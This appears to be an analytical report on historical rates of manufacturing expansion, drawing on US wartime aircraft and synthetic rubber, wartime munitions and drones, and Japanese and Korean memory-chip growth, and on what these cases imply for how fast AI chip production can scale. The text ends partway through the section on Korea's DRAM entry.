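# How fast manufacturing capacity has grown in the past, and what that implies for AI chip production

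## What counts as manufacturing capacity, and how its growth is measured

Manufacturing capacity is the most that a set of factories can produce in a given period. It changes slowly because firms have to put up buildings, order machines that other firms must first build, and train people to run them. When demand jumps, output can rise only as fast as these steps allow. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks artificial intelligence, estimates that the computing power of all AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. How long chipmakers can support such growth depends partly on how fast factories can expand, and there is evidence on this from wartime aircraft plants, memory chips, display screens, solar panels and batteries. Interpreting a growth rate from any of these industries requires knowing exactly what grew.

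### Capacity, output, installed base and computing power

The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines capacity as sustainable maximum output, the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs to run the equipment it has. The Federal Reserve estimates capacity by dividing production by the share of capacity that plants report using. These reports come from a US Census Bureau survey of roughly 7,500 plants and depend on plant managers' judgement. If production is 100 and plants run at 80% of capacity, capacity is 100/0.8 = 125.

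Chipmakers measure capacity in a more physical unit, the wafer start. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory (a "fab") makes many chips at once. *The chip landscape*, a paper based on the OECD's database of fabs, defines capacity as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process per month. The count depends on the wafers' diameter, but not on the type of chip, its size or the share of chips that work. The OECD database converts capacity to 8-inch equivalents. AI chips are made on 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so a fab that can process 40,000 of them a month is listed as 90,000.

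Output is what factories actually produce, which may be well under capacity. The installed base is everything in use, accumulated over years. Computing power differs from the number of chips because a newer chip does more work than an older one. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips into this unit by their maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that the conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software.

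These quantities can grow at very different rates in the same year. For example, a hypothetical chipmaker might enlarge its factories by 20%, raise their utilisation from 75% to 90%, and switch to a chip 1.5 times as fast.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (chips a year) | 100 | 120 | 1.2x |
| Output (chips made) | 75 | 108 | 1.44x |
| Installed base (chips in use at year's end) | 150 | 258 | 1.72x |
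| Computing power of the year's output (in year-1 chips) | 75 | 162 | 2.16x |

All four multipliers are correct, but anyone who took 2.16x as the speed at which the factories grew would be badly wrong. Growth in the installed base is especially misleading. If output had stayed flat at 75 chips, the base would still have grown 1.5x, because it was small relative to a year's production. Chip counts and computing power also grow at different rates in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of TPUs (the AI chips that Google designs) shipped rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their computing power doubled.

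### Growth rates and doubling times

To compare expansions of different lengths, one converts each to a compound annual rate. If a quantity goes from X₀ to Xₙ in n years, the annual multiplier g is

g = (Xₙ / X₀)^(1/n)

and the doubling time, in years, is

T = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A quantity that rises eightfold in three years therefore has a multiplier of 2x and a doubling time of one year.

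| Annual multiplier | Growth per year | Doubling time | Total after 3 years | Total after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07x | 7% | 10.2 years | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 1.3x | 30% | 2.6 years | 2.2x | 3.7x |
| 2x | 100% | 1 year | 8x | 32x |
| 2.6x | 160% | 8.7 months | 17.6x | 119x |

Companies routinely quote annual growth rates for capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, forecasts that its CoWoS capacity will grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19x over the five years (The Standard, *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030*). CoWoS is the packaging process that joins AI processors to their memory. TSMC also projects growth of 70% a year for its newest chip processes from 2026 to 2028, but this covers only two years at the start of a new product's life, when capacity is still small and almost any addition is a large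 percentage increase.

The formula uses only the first and last figures, so it doesn't show how growth varied in between. An industry that grows from 100 to 300 in one year, then to 330 and 364 in the next two, averages 1.54x per year over the three years, even though most of the growth came in the first. "Sustained" growth here means an average over at least three consecutive years. This excludes single-year growth rates, but one year of very fast growth can still raise the average.

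### Three ways to raise output

The quickest way to get more output from a factory is to run it more intensively. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Instructions for the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2010) asked managers for two maximum output levels, "full production" under normal conditions and "national emergency production". The second is the most a plant could sustain for a year or more by adding shifts, running as close to 168 hours a week as possible, and bringing old machines back into service. The Bureau still collects both figures, and the Defense Department uses the results to judge whether industry could meet demand in an emergency, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*.

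The gain from running existing factories harder depends on how much of their capacity is unused. US manufacturers ran at 75.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to the July release of the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). A return to the 1994–95 high of 84.6% would raise output by about 12%, and reaching 100% would raise it by 32%. Either would be a one-time gain. Advanced chip lines have less unused capacity. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some process steps to other fabs.

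Conversion, which means switching existing plant from one product to another, can go much further. A car factory can turn to military vehicles, and a line that makes phone processors can make AI processors on the same process. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would reduce phone production but allow about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, provided that memory and packaging were available. The trade-off is worse in memory, because each bit of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips need, takes roughly as much wafer capacity as three bits of ordinary memory.

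Only new plant adds capacity to the economy as a whole, but it is also the slowest route. Chiam and colleagues reported that TSMC could not simply install more 3-nanometre machines in 2026 because it first had to build more cleanroom space (the dust-free halls where chip tools stand). They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years.

Historical growth rates usually blend the three. This matters when applying a past rate to a new case, because growth by conversion stops when nothing suitable is left to convert, and growth from extra shifts stops once plants run 168 hours a week.

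### How an AI chip is made

To print the finest patterns on a leading-edge wafer, a fab needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The fab puts each wafer through a long sequence of printing, depositing and etching, then cuts it into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of AI chip components gives a usual yield, the fraction of dies that pass testing, of 50% to 85% on advanced processes, with lower yields for larger dies.

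Meanwhile, three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the standard working-memory chip. In the last major step, TSMC places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer and mounts the assembly on a base. This process is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. A packaging failure destroys the good die and the memory already attached. Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip goes on sale about ten weeks after its wafer is complete and eight weeks after packaging begins.

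Every finished chip needs all of these inputs in fixed amounts, so the number of chips is the smallest of the numbers that each input would allow:

chips = min(chips the wafers allow, chips the HBM allows, chips the packaging allows)

Suppose there are enough wafers for 1.5 million AI chips, memory for 1.2 million and packaging capacity for 1 million. Output is limited to 1 million chips, and doubling the wafer supply would not raise it. Raising packaging capacity by 50% would increase output by only 20%, because memory would then be the limit. The growth rate of a single input can therefore differ from the growth rate of AI chip production.

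The input that limits AI chip production has changed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but more memory and packaging had to come mostly from new production lines. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that the main shortage was of 3-nanometre wafers.

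The number of EUV machines is a more distant limit. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a website of AI projections, assumes about 700 machines by 2031, enough in theory to add 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI computing from 2026 onwards (measured by the electricity the chips draw). It projects much lower actual production because memory and packaging will limit output.

### Four factors in the growth of computing power

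When wafers are the limit and fabs are full, the computing power made in a year is the number of wafers the fabs can process, times the share that goes to AI chips, times the computing power a wafer would hold if every die on it worked, times the yield. Growth rates of multiplied quantities multiply too, so:

growth in computing power = growth in wafer capacity × growth in AI's share of wafers × growth in performance per wafer × growth in yield

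Performance has to be measured per wafer because designers also make chips faster by making them bigger, which uses more silicon. Dean (2025) corrects for this in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. He expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 but 2.4 times the size, which leaves a gain of 2.5x per unit of area over three years, or about 1.35x a year. He put growth in chip production, measured by area, at 1.65x a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.2x a year.

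Wafer capacity and performance per wafer can keep growing for decades, but yield and AI's share of wafers cannot exceed 100%. A processor with a 50% yield can gain at most 2x from better yields, and one at 85% can gain less than 1.2x. AI's share is limited in the same way. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and model 86% for 2027. The share would grow about 1.45x in that one year, and could grow at most another 1.16x afterwards.

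Plausible annual growth rates are 1.15x for wafer capacity, which Dean assumed for TSMC's advanced lines, 1.35x for performance per wafer, and 1.45x for AI's share of wafers, with yield unchanged. AI computing power then grows 2.25x a year, although the fabs grow only 15%. Once AI has all the wafers, the same growth in fabs and performance gives 1.55x. A few years of very fast growth in AI computing are therefore poor evidence that factories can expand quickly. Dean expected wafer supply to start slowing chip production only after 2027, but the 3-nanometre shortage came sooner.

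### Choosing the cases to compare

A reference class is a set of past cases used to judge what is likely or possible in a new one, and the choice of class can determine the answer. According to the February release of the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), US manufacturing capacity grew 1.3% a year on average from 1995 to 2026, a rate at which it doubles in about 54 years. That rate is far too low to apply to chipmakers with record orders, because most American factories in those decades had no reason to expand quickly.

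Wartime arms plants and the fastest electronics booms form a very different class, chosen because they were fast. They are a legitimate basis for an upper bound, since the question there is how quickly an industry can grow when nearly everything favours it. Even so, the fastest expansion on record is only a soft ceiling, because a higher rate may have been possible that nobody had the money or the need to attempt.

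The same cases are a poor guide to what will typically happen. Lists of great expansions seldom include firms that ordered factories and then ran out of money, or finished them after demand had gone, so they make fast growth look easier than it was. Growth rates also tend to fall as industries get larger, which makes it misleading to compare rates without considering size. A workshop that goes from one machine to three and an industry that goes from 10,000 to 30,000 have both tripled, but the industry needs suppliers on a much larger scale. Each growth rate should therefore be given with its unit, its starting size and the number of years it lasted.

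Histories of single expansions show the most extreme growth rates and the circumstances behind them, while long data series for one industry, such as world wafer capacity, show the ordinary rates between bursts. Studies across many technologies measure how growth slows with size. Figures on the current AI build-out show what chipmakers and their suppliers are achieving now. Comparing who bore the risk of unsold output helps explain why some industries built so much sooner than others. Forecasts of AI computing power are weaker evidence because they reflect forecasters' assumptions about factories, which readers can check against the other sources.

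## Emergency production in the Second World War and in Ukraine

American factories built 2,141 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. Governments have seldom wanted a complicated product so urgently, and the records are good enough to separate the growth of the factories from the growth of their output. The table uses figures from two official history chapters, *The Production Record* and *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, the second of which is in The Army Air Forces in World War II. Airframe weight is the weight of the planes without their engines, plus spare parts. Floor space covers the plants that made airframes, engines, propellers and gliders.

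| Year | Military planes | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight (million lb) | Annual multiplier | Floor space at start of year (million sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – | 9.5 |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8x | 24.6 | – | 13.1 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2x | 90.5 | 3.7x | 25.5 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5x | 314.8 | 3.5x | – |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8x | 758.8 | 2.4x | 117.1 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1x | 1,101.1 | 1.5x | 175.0 |
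| 1945 (to August) | 46,001 | – | 580.3 | – | 167.4 |

### Planes, pounds and floor space

Between 1940 and 1944 annual plane production rose 16-fold, or 2.0x a year. Airframe weight produced rose 45-fold, from 24.6 million pounds (about 11,000 tonnes) to 1.1 billion, or 2.6x a year. Weight grew faster because planes got bigger. The average plane with its spares weighed about 4,100 pounds in 1940 and 11,400 in 1944, or 2.8 times as much. Nearly half the planes made in 1941 were trainers. By 1944 trainers were 8% of the total, and heavy bomber output had risen from 61 a year to 16,045.

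*The Production Record* treats weight as a more accurate index of output than the number of planes, and German figures support this. Germany built just under 60% more planes in 1944 than in 1943, but total airframe weight rose only 23% because it was shifting to small defensive fighters. Two other measures of American output grew at rates between those for the number of planes and their total weight. From 1940 to 1944, engine horsepower rose about 27-fold and the value of finished aircraft about 30-fold, both close to 2.3x a year.

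Growth in the number of planes also depends on whether civilian planes are counted. American firms made 6,785 civilian aircraft in 1940, more than their military total, and had almost stopped making them by 1942. Including them raises the 1940 base to 12,813 planes and lowers growth from 2.0x to 1.7x a year. Growth measured by weight would change less, because most civilian planes were much lighter.

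No other country in the war matched the American growth rate. Over the same four years, aircraft production grew 1.6x a year in Japan from a base of 4,768 planes, 1.4x in Germany from 10,826 and 1.15x in Britain from 15,049.

Floor space is the closest measure of capacity over time in the record. It grew from 13.1 million square feet in January 1940 to 175 million in December 1943, about 13-fold, or 1.9x a year for four years. *The Production Record* allows for subcontractors and puts the increase at perhaps twelvefold, which is nearly the same annual rate. The rest of the 45-fold rise in the weight of aircraft produced came from longer hours, better methods and larger planes, which raised output per square foot 3.4-fold. Each year, floor space grew 1.9x and output per square foot grew 1.35x, so the weight produced grew 2.6x.

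### How the industry expanded

British and French orders started the expansion of American aircraft production. Trying to catch up with the German air force, the two countries ordered more than 1,500 American planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and thousands more in 1940. By February 1941 they had committed $123 million to enlarging American plants and speeding up production, and had increased American aircraft-engine capacity about fourfold. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* judges that these orders brought the eventual peak in production forward by as much as a year.

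In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. Almost no contracts followed that summer, while manufacturers and Congress argued over profit limits and tax treatment. Seven weeks after Congress had voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Congress changed the tax rules in October, and from then on the government paid most of the cost of new plants, largely through its Defense Plant Corporation.

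The early growth came mainly from plants that already existed. In the summer of 1940, officials estimated that these plants could make 15,000 planes a year, about 2.5 times as many as the military received in 1940, because most had been working little more than one shift. Firms added shifts and built extensions. Output more than tripled in 1941, although none of the new combat-plane factories authorised after June 1940 had produced an aircraft by the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

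Through 1941, car makers refused to convert their lines to war production unless their rivals did the same, for fear of losing their place in a booming market. The government built new plants for them instead. After Pearl Harbor, the War Production Board halted passenger car production from the end of January 1942. By June, about 66% of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work, although the companies had earlier claimed that only 10% or 15% could be. Car makers built well over half of all the aircraft engines made during the war.

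Car companies assembled far fewer complete planes. Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a report for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, described aircraft-engine plants as giant machine shops. They were therefore similar to car-engine plants, but airframe assembly needed high ceilings and wide bays that car factories lacked. Ford assembled B-24 bombers at Willow Run in Michigan, a huge government-financed plant designed from the start to mass-produce them. The plant took so long to reach volume that Army officials suggested a government takeover in September 1943. In August 1944 it built 428 bombers, and over that year it produced more airframe weight than any other plant in the country.

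New factories needed machine tools, which a small specialist industry made. Of the money the Army Air Forces directed into plants, 61% went on machinery and equipment and 35% on buildings. The bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its tools by 1 January 1942 but had only half of them by then. Almost every large aircraft firm blamed tool shortages for delays at some time between 1940 and 1943. After Pearl Harbor the government pooled the common types of tool and assigned them to manufacturers, and by the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed. Manufacturers then complained mainly about aluminium shortages, until a national allocation scheme and better fabrication eased them in the summer of 1943.

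Aircraft firms also subcontracted more of their work. They had avoided this before the war for fear of training competitors, but by January 1942 some were subcontracting half of it. *The Production Record* puts subcontractors' share of airframe weight at about 30%, while Levenson puts their share of airframe production at a fifth. Neither figure can be exact, because several layers of firms were subcontracting to one another.

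The aircraft workforce grew from at most 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943. Most recruits had never built an aircraft, so firms switched from having skilled craftsmen fit each plane together on the floor to assembly lines that divided the work into small tasks. Women's share of workers in the main airframe plants rose from about 5% in January 1942 to 40% in August 1944. Turnover was so high that in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added. Managers were even scarcer, because the five leading airframe firms grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later.

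Long production runs need a fixed design, but the planes often had to be changed in response to combat. The Army let factories build a standard model and send finished planes to separate modification centres, which fitted extra armour, guns, fuel tanks or radio equipment. These centres were expensive and employed more than 45,000 people at their peak, but they kept the assembly lines moving.

### Delays, and why growth stopped

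The Army Air Forces in World War II gives average times for bringing plants into full production:

| Step | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| Build a new assembly plant | 31 months (18 to the first acceptable plane) |
| Switch a working plant to another type of plane | 28 months |
| Build a new engine plant | 23 months |
| Convert a car-engine factory | About 23 months |
| Expand a working plant | 21 months |

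Converting an engine factory took almost as long as building a new one, because the special machinery took as long to make as the plant did to build. Most of the new plants reached full operation in 1943, about three years after Roosevelt's call. In December 1942, the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were still running at 20% of capacity or less.

US monthly aircraft output peaked at 9,113 planes in March 1944, then fell because the military cut its requirements. By the end of 1943 the country had more munitions capacity than it needed. Employment in the aircraft industry dropped 14% between late 1943 and August 1944, while the weight of aircraft delivered held up. The 1.1x growth in the number of planes made in 1944 therefore doesn't reflect a physical limit, and the industry could probably have made more if the military had wanted them.

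### Did factories become more productive?

The weight of airframe accepted per employee per month rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944. At Boeing's Seattle plant, a B-17 bomber took 35,400 hours of labour in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Economists have long cited such figures as evidence of learning by doing, in which a plant needs less labour per unit as it gains experience. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the government sent its orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. A plant's improvement may therefore have caused its high output rather than resulted from it.

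Ilzetzki (2023) addresses this problem in *Learning by Necessity*, using monthly archive records for 61 plants making 83 models of aircraft, in 204 combinations of plant and model. For each combination, he measured aircraft output relative to labour and capital, adjusting for how intensively the plant ran its equipment. To isolate changes in demand unrelated to a plant's own performance, he used as an instrument the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. The reasoning is that the military's demand for bombers or fighters depended on the course of the war, not on the efficiency of any single factory. The method would go wrong if planners had favoured a type because all its makers were becoming more efficient together, but there is little sign of that in the history of wartime procurement.

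In the average plant, 1% more demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. If that held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would become about a quarter more productive and would need more workers, hours and machines to supply the rest of the increase. The productivity response was 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already heavily used when the war began. These plants were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods and sent more work to outside firms, while plants with slack used their spare capacity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", and it is evidence against the view that a factory at full capacity cannot respond to higher demand.

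The economic historian Alexander Field reaches a much gloomier conclusion about manufacturing as a whole. In *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, Field (2026) reports that total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) fell in US manufacturing between 1941 and 1948, and fell more sharply between 1941 and 1945. He attributes this mainly to firms switching from goods they knew how to make to goods they did not. In an earlier draft, Field (2025) adds that later learning made up only part of the loss. Field's book disputes the idea of wartime production miracles, and Rockoff (2025) called it persuasively argued.

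Both findings can be true, because Ilzetzki compares aircraft plants that had already begun making planes, while Field's average includes the drop in efficiency when a firm stopped making a product it had mastered. The C-46 transport shows both effects. Curtiss needed 113,000 labor hours to build one in January 1943 and 49,500 a year later, a large improvement from a very poor start. Wartime growth rates leave out that initial loss of efficiency, as well as the cars and other goods that firms didn't make.

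A similar doubt applies to Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers to one design, which are the textbook case of learning by doing. According to Peter Thompson's 2001 study, much of the gain that earlier writers had credited to experience came from the yards' continued investment in equipment.

### Synthetic rubber

In early 1942 Japan's conquest of South-East Asia cut off 97% of America's natural rubber, and the country had almost no synthetic rubber industry. The main substitute was GR-S, a general-purpose rubber for tyres. According to the polymer-science site pslc.ws, American plants made 3,721 tons of it in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives the same figure for 1945, in long tons of 2,240 pounds.

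Growth averaged 5.9x a year over those three years, but almost all of it came from the 49-fold jump in 1943, which started from almost nothing. From 1943 to 1945 the average was 2.0x a year. The programme replaced a lost supply without enlarging it. Total US consumption of natural and synthetic rubber was 710,783 long tons in 1944, below the 781,258 of 1941.

The United States did not have to invent synthetic rubber. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, traces the material to the German firm I. G. Farben, which shared patents with Standard Oil of New Jersey. German chemists had a working tyre rubber by 1938. But the United States lacked a plan, and a Standard Oil executive who asked officials in January 1939 could find none.

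By November 1940 the United States had a design for a synthetic rubber industry, based on Standard Oil's proposals. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, cancelled it in February 1941 to avoid spending public money on expensive plants. The hardest part was butadiene, a gas that makes up three-quarters of the rubber. It had no other commercial use, so there were no existing plants to convert, and construction of new ones had not begun at the time of Pearl Harbor. In 1942 the Rubber Survey Committee recommended adding 140,000 long tons a year of rubber capacity and making no more changes to the existing plans. The first butadiene plant was finished in April 1943, fourteen months after the fall of Singapore.

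How soon the rubber arrived depended heavily on the process used to make butadiene. Standard Oil's design made it from petroleum by a method that nobody had tried at scale. Officials later allowed some plants to make it from alcohol, a simpler process that needed less capital. All three large alcohol plants opened in 1943 and ran far above their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants started only in 1944 and ran below theirs. The alcohol plants supplied 321,370 of the 425,360 long tons of butadiene made by the end of June 1944, about three-quarters. Field concludes that starting with alcohol would have been quicker and cheaper in wartime, although petroleum was the cheaper raw material in the long run and became the basis of the post-war industry.

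### Tanks, shells and drones

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares several of these cases to estimate how a sudden surge in demand affects production. For each case, it gives the annual multiplier before and after the shock. The last column here is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
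|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière summarise the evidence as an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". Four of the six rows fit that range. Rubber is far above it, and FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, are below it. The full range is 1.2 to 4.7 times. Leaving out rubber is reasonable because its multiplier mostly reflects a base near zero.

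The drone row is harder to interpret. The same report describes FPV production growing from artisan workshops to more than 2 million units a year. At the row's rate of 1.32x a year, a hundredfold increase would take almost 17 years, so the row probably covers something broader than the drones made for Ukraine. The fighter row's 2.8x a year looks high. The official series shows American fighter production rising from 4,416 in 1941 to 38,873 in 1944, which is 2.1x a year, so the 2.8x must come from a different span or count.

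The ratio between growth rates before and after a shock is hard to apply to another industry because slow growth beforehand makes it larger. American tank production grew faster than fighter production after the shock, 4.47x against 2.8x, but it ranks lower in the last column because it was already growing quickly. The "after" rate matters more for an upper bound, but the table gives no starting quantities or durations. For aircraft, where both are known, the growth rate fell every year from 1941 to 1944. Denain and Rivière say that production can hold these faster rates for years while demand lasts, but the aircraft record supports this only for the average rate.

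### How far the wartime record applies to chips

The delays are probably the part of the wartime experience that applies most directly to chips. Even with government funding and construction crews working around the clock after Pearl Harbor, new aircraft plants took a year and a half to deliver their first acceptable plane. Chipmakers go through the same steps of building, tooling and tuning, and money cannot quickly fix a problem like TSMC's shortage of cleanroom space in 2026. Chip production is also limited by its scarcest input, as the rubber programme was. The United States could build rubber-finishing plants quickly and still have to wait for butadiene.

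Converting existing factories would work much less well for AI chips. The wartime aircraft programme could use the machine tools, factories and managers of the car industry, then one of the largest mass producers in the world. No other industry owns EUV machines, so chipmakers can convert only their own lines, such as those that now make phone processors.

Aircraft factories also began on one shift, with craftsmen fitting planes together by hand, so extra shifts and assembly lines brought very large gains. Leading-edge fabs already run day and night with highly automated equipment. Ilzetzki's result suggests that even plants at full capacity can improve under pressure, but the plants he studied were adopting mass production for the first time. A chipmaker also cannot send a finished processor to a modification centre to correct its design.

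Even if leading-edge wafer capacity grew as fast as wartime floor space did, at 1.9x a year for four years, AI computing power would grow about 2.6x a year. This assumes Dean's estimate of 1.35x a year for performance per unit of silicon, and no change in yield or AI's share of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing power has grown 3.3x a year since 2022.

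## Japanese and Korean memory-chip expansion, 1975 to 1995

Memory chips are a closer precedent for AI chips than aircraft are, because chipmakers produce both in fabs. Between 1975 and 1995, first Japanese and then South Korean firms took over much of the DRAM market. Each DRAM generation stored four times as many bits as the last. The 64K chip (about 64,000 bits) went on sale in 1980, the 256K chip in 1982, the 1M chip (about a million bits) in 1985 and the 4M chip in 1989. Firms could therefore ship far more bits without processing many more wafers.

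Most of the Japanese figures in the table come from a 1986 trade investigation by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), and the Korean wafer and bit figures come from a similar one in 1993. Japan's share of sales by merchant producers, which are firms that make chips to sell to others, comes from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (Kim, 1997), a study of the Korean industry, gives Samsung's share of the memory market.

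| Measure | Start | End | Years | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: share of merchant chip sales | 20% (1975) | 40% (1985) | 10 | 1.07x |
| Japan: MOS memory chips made | 311 million (1982) | 1,152 million (1984) | 2 | 1.9x |
| Japan: investment by chipmakers | $1.6 billion (1983) | $2.6 billion (1985, estimate) | 2 | 1.3x |
| Samsung: share of memory-chip market | 1.4% (1986) | 10.2% (1993) | 7 | 1.3x |
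| Korea: DRAM wafer capacity per year | 1.92 million (1990) | 2.08 million (1993, projected) | 3 | 1.03x |
| Korea: DRAM wafer starts per year | 1.59 million (1990) | 1.95 million (1993, projected) | 3 | 1.07x |
| Korea: DRAM bits made | 458 trillion (1991) | 1,205 trillion (1993, projected) | 2 | 1.6x |

The Korean data up to September 1992 are the most reliable, because all three Korean DRAM makers answered the commission's questionnaire. Their projections for 1993 are less reliable, because the firms had a reason to predict slow growth. The commission was deciding whether Korean exports threatened American producers. The Japanese investment figures are a market research firm's estimates. MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) memory includes more than DRAM, which made up only about 31% of the Japanese total in 1983.

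### Japan's expansion

American merchant firms supplied the whole US DRAM market in 1975 and only 5% of it in 1986, according to the Cato Institute. Japan became the world's largest chip supplier that year, which the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan attributes to rising memory production and steady domestic demand for consumer electronics. By the late 1980s Japanese firms held more than 70% of the world DRAM market. But market share is a poor measure of factory growth because it also rises when rivals leave, and AMD, Intel, Mostek and Motorola had all stopped making DRAMs by early 1986.

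Japan's output of MOS memory chips rose 2.4x in 1983 and 1.6x in 1984. These figures count chips rather than bits, but part of the growth came from higher yields and larger wafers, so the number of wafers processed probably grew more slowly. Japanese firms were moving to six-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of four-inch ones. They planned to open 18 six-inch fabs between July 1984 and December 1986, while American and European merchant firms planned a combined 16.

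This expansion built on technology that Japanese firms already had. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, describe how Japanese firms licensed a great deal of American technology in the 1960s and 1970s. Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, then state-owned, later passed designs and production methods for 64K and 256K chips to other Japanese firms at little cost. Firms with DRAM experience could bring a new generation into production quickly. Hitachi offered samples of its 256K chip in early 1982 and reached production quantities a year later. Other Japanese makers took between a few months and two years to go from samples to production quantities.

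Japanese chipmakers doubled their investment to $3.2 billion in 1984, then cut it by about 19% in 1985. From 1983 to 1985 they invested $7.4 billion, almost 14% more than American merchant firms. In January 1985 one investment analyst warned of excess capacity in Japan, though he still expected spending to rise by 25% or more that year. But personal computer sales fell, and the price of a 64K chip dropped to less than half its 1984 average. A group of American DRAM makers surveyed by the USITC used about 95% of their capacity in 1984 and 55% in 1985.

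In the USITC's 1986 report, a commissioner compared the slump with the one in 1975, citing a market research firm's account of the boom that preceded it. Buyers who could not get chips had doubled or tripled their orders or placed the same order with several suppliers, and chipmakers mistook the inflated totals for real demand. Cancellations began to increase rapidly in late 1974. A chipmaker deciding how much to build in a shortage has the same difficulty telling how much of its orders reflect real demand.

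Flamm's *Mismanaged Trade* treats the 1986 US–Japan semiconductor agreement as an experiment in managing trade. The agreement addressed Japanese export prices and committed both governments to avoid policies that would encourage excessive growth in chip capacity. It may therefore explain some of the slowdown in Japanese chip-plant construction after 1985, although the collapse in prices was enough to cause a slowdown.

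### Korea's entry

In 1983 South Korea's chip industry mainly assembled chips from dies made elsewhere, and wafer processing accounted for only about 4% of the country's semiconductor production. That February, Samsung's founder, Lee Byung Chul, decided to invest heavily in memory. Samsung had a working 64K DRAM by November, set up a factory for it in 1984 and began selling it that September, 19 months after the decision. Sales began only ten months after Samsung had a working chip, so the company must have been planning the factory while its engineers were still developing the product.

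Samsung could move this quickly because it bought much of the technology it needed. It licensed designs for 64K and 256K DRAMs from Micron in the United States and other memory technology from Sharp in Japan. A Samsung subsidiary in Silicon Valley developed products and transferred them to Korea for mass production. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Samsung had also persuaded Korean engineers working in the United States to return home. One of them, Lee Jong Gil, headed the research centre that produced the first fully working 256M DRAM in August 1994.

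Korean firms also bought their equipment, and in 1994 they still imported 91% of their chipmaking machinery by value, about half of it from Japan. Kim reports a view from Hyundai's research institute that this was partly an advantage, because Korean firms could pick the best American or Japanese machine for each step, while Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their usual suppliers. The Korean firms then worked on yields. Samsung put planners, development engineers and production workers into joint teams to find the causes of faulty chips, and by 1993 its yields on 4M DRAMs were reportedly above 80%.

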